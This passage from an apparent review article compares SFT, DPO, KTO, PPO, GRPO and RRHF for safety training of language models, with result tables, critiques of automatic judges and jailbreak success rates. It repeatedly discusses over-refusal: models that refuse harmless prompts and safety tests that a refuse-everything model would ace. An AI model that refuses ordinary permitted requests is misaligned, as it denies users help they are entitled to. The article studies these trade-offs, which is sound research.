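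The abstract describes the combination of SFT and DPO as the best on every measure, but SFT alone was more harmless. The differences are too small to settle the question, since each percentage comes from 50 prompts and DPO's drop from 42% to 36% amounts to three responses. Pant picked the harmlessness prompts by searching for the words "kill", "murder" and "rape", and counted a response as harmless if a general reward model gave it at least −3. That score reflects overall quality, so a clumsy but safe answer could count as harmful. DPO training also made only one pass through the data, compared with two for SFT, and updated only a small set of added parameters.

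The benefit of SFT depends on what the model imitates. Karouzos and colleagues found that after SFT on the original cybercrime responses, their models scored only about 40% for safety on violence. Some of those responses may have been preferred only because the alternative was worse. Among the methods that did not use the larger model's answers, KTO applied to OLMo without SFT had the highest safety score on violence. SFT therefore seems to prepare a model for preference training when the responses are safe, but may not when they are merely preferred.

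### What online sampling adds

PPO differs from ordinary DPO in both its loss and its online sampling. Xu and colleagues nearly separated the effects of these two differences by using an iterated form of DPO. In each round, the current model generated new responses, a learned reward model ranked them, and they used DPO to train the model on the resulting pairs. The latest model became the reference model for the next round.

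All the runs in the next table started from the model fine-tuned on safe responses.

| Method | Safety rate (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the unfiltered dataset | 71.8 | −1.62 |
| Iterated DPO, one round | 86.7 | −3.22 |
| Iterated DPO, two rounds | 99.7 | −3.27 |
| Iterated DPO, four rounds | 99.9 | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.6 | 4.47 |

After two rounds, iterated DPO was as safe as PPO. It used the same loss as ordinary DPO, so the loss cannot explain the 28-point gap between ordinary DPO and PPO. The improvement must have come from the new responses, the reward model's labels or both, but the experiment does not separate their effects. The result fits Xu and colleagues' argument that DPO goes wrong mainly on responses missing from its dataset, because fresh samples add such responses to the training data.

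Iterated DPO remained less helpful than PPO, however. After four rounds, its helpfulness score was more than seven points lower. With the original Llama 7B, iterated DPO also scored lower on helpfulness (−2.79, against 0.66 for PPO), though its safety rate was slightly higher (100.0%, against 98.6%). This may be because DPO learns only which response in a pair the reward model scored higher, whereas PPO also uses the size of the difference. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

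Online sampling is not always necessary. Janiak and colleagues' DPO model was about as safe as their PPO model, even though it trained on no newly sampled responses. Each of its preference pairs contrasted a safe response with an unsafe one, so a reward model was less necessary for finding that contrast in new samples.

The best-of-16 test also shows that a reward model reduces harm much more when the policy trains on its scores than when it only selects among sampled answers. On DataAdvisor, 91.3% of the SFT model's answers were harmful. If that rate were the same for every prompt, 16 independent samples would include at least one safe answer for about 77% of prompts. Yet the answer the reward model selected was harmful on 73.9% of prompts. Either the safe answers were concentrated on a few prompts, or the reward model often failed to select them. PPO training with the same reward model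 reduced the harmful rate to 2.0%, probably because learning to refuse one request made the model more likely to refuse others.

Sampling online helps little if the reward model favours the wrong responses. Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, the online method that compares several responses to each prompt. The safety scores were 43.9% on cybercrime and 39.5% on violence when the reward model was trained on the original cybercrime pairs, and 99.8% and 95.6% when the reward model was trained on the larger model's answers.

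That contrast exaggerates the effect of the reward model. The second run started from a version of Llama that had already been trained to imitate the larger model's answers. On OLMo, that SFT stage alone produced almost exactly the same scores, so GRPO may have had little left to add. A cleaner test would run GRPO twice from the same model and change only the reward model.

### Tuning effort

PPO has more settings than the other methods, and poor choices can make it look worse than it is. Xu and colleagues rescaled the advantages in each batch, used larger batches and slowly updated the reference model. These changes made little difference on HH, but on introductory programming problems they raised the share solved within five attempts from 18.0% to 44.4%. The SFT model had solved 38.6%, so PPO with the original settings had made the model much worse at these problems.

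Something similar may have happened in the study by Karouzos and colleagues. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the larger model's answers, PPO was the only method that scored below 95% on violence. The researchers mention PPO's known instability when discussing its weak results on summaries. Their safety results are therefore weak evidence against PPO in general.

Developers can also tune a method to avoid over-refusal. Janiak and colleagues adjusted PPO's KL penalty to keep the divergence from the reference model below 6, because false refusals rose steeply above that. They don't describe a similar adjustment for DPO or KTO. A looser limit might have made PPO look safer on the dangerous prompts while making it worse for ordinary users.

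### Judges, and tests that reward refusal

In *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety* (2024), researchers at Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 11B with DPO, KTO and nine other methods, using the same starting model and the same 47,077 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs each time. They used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, to evaluate the responses to a set of harmful prompts and to a second set that disguised such requests.

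| Training | Safe responses to plain prompts (%) | Disguised prompts that succeeded (%) | Jailbreaks that succeeded (%) | Score on MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.42 | 45.60 | 61.49 | 1.2 |
| DPO | 99.30 | 1.04 | 3.05 | 0.4 |
| KTO | 98.67 | 1.11 | 1.86 | 0.1 |

DPO was very slightly safer on plain prompts, and KTO was better against jailbreaks, one of the four kinds of disguised prompt. The researchers' headline result is a rise in the average safety score from 57.64% to 99.90%. The higher score came from the best of the other methods, IPO and a version of DPO that allows for wrong labels. Almost every method scored above 95%, so the remaining differences give developers little basis for choosing among them.

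The researchers also report that safety training made Falcon worse at mathematics. Its scores did fall, but it had answered only 1.2% of the MATH problems correctly before the training. A model that could already do mathematics would better test the trade-off between safety and mathematical ability. Scores for reasoning and general knowledge hardly changed, while instruction-following fell from 38.7% to 37.3% with DPO and 36.3% with KTO.

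More seriously, a model that refused every prompt would score perfectly on the two safety tests. In *Suan*, DPO's low rate of unsafe answers came with frequent refusals of harmless prompts. The Falcon study, Xu and colleagues, and Karouzos and colleagues did not test for such refusals, so the models with their highest safety scores could be frustrating to use.

Janiak and colleagues measured false refusals, and for the preference-trained LLaMA-7B models nearly all the rates were below 2.5%. The highest was 5.2%, for PPO on AlpacaEval. But they used ordinary instructions, few of which sound dangerous, so a model could pass the test and still refuse to explain how a lock works. The choice of judge model also mattered. LLaMA-3.1-70B's judgments of whether a model had wrongly refused matched GPT-4o's at least 98.8% of the time, but matched those of the smaller GPT-4o-mini only about half the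 time.

Automatic judges can also misclassify safe responses. In the Singlish study, the model trained with SFT and then KTO refused 99.6% of unsafe prompts, yet the toxicity classifier flagged 8.7% of its responses to those prompts, so at least 8.3% of the responses were counted as both refusals and toxic. Some refusals may have repeated offensive words from the prompt, which the classifier would flag even though they harm no one. KTO without SFT refused far fewer unsafe prompts but had a lower toxicity rate, 5.5%. Of the seven models in the Singlish table above, it had the lowest toxicity rate but also the second-lowest refusal rate.

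A moderation tool can make the opposite mistake and rate an incoherent reply to a dangerous request as safe, because it checks whether the text is harmful. Karouzos and colleagues also limited safety responses to 128 tokens, which could cut off a long answer before it became dangerous. Human judges would catch some of these errors, but none of these studies used them for its main safety scores.

### RRHF and a comparison of the four methods

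RRHF is missing from most recent safety experiments. Xu and colleagues tested it on HH alongside DPO and PPO, but did not test KTO. GPT-4 preferred RRHF's response to the one crowdworkers had chosen in 28% of comparisons, compared with 55% for DPO and 57% for PPO. Those comparisons did not score harmlessness separately, so a model could win them by being more helpful. Song and colleagues separately scored responses to harmlessness prompts, and RRHF and DPO were within half a point of each other.

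The Falcon study tested a close relative of RRHF, the ranking loss with a margin from SLiC-HF. The model trained with it gave safe responses to 99.84% of plain prompts, and 0.44% of disguised prompts succeeded in getting an unsafe response. Unlike RRHF, this version measured change from the reference model and had no SFT term, so RRHF might behave quite differently. It is unclear whether anyone has trained the same model with RLHF, DPO, KTO and RRHF and measured how harmless each version is.

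The table compares the standard form of each method. The failures come from different experiments and examples, so they do not show which method fails most often.

| | RLHF with PPO | DPO | KTO | RRHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Preference pairs for the reward model, and prompts for the policy | Preference pairs | Single responses labelled desirable or undesirable | Two or more ranked responses to each prompt |
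| Baseline | The reference model, through a KL penalty | The reference model's probability for each response | The reference model, and the policy's average distance from it | None |
| Models in memory | Usually four | Two | Two | One or two |
| Sampling | New responses throughout training | A fixed set | A fixed set | Usually a fixed set, from any source |
| Treatment of harmful examples | The reward model learns to score them lower, and PPO makes low-scoring responses rarer | Training lowers their probability relative to the preferred response, but favours a harmful response if it wins its pair | Training pushes them below the reference point, but largely ignores those it misjudges badly | Training pushes them down only while they outscore a better response, and imitates them if they rank first |
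| Known safety failure | Over-refusal when the policy over-optimises its harmlessness score | Fewer refusals after training on pairs of similar refusals | No gain in safety when base models learned from harmful responses and ordinary answers | Imitation of the least harmful answer when every candidate is harmful |
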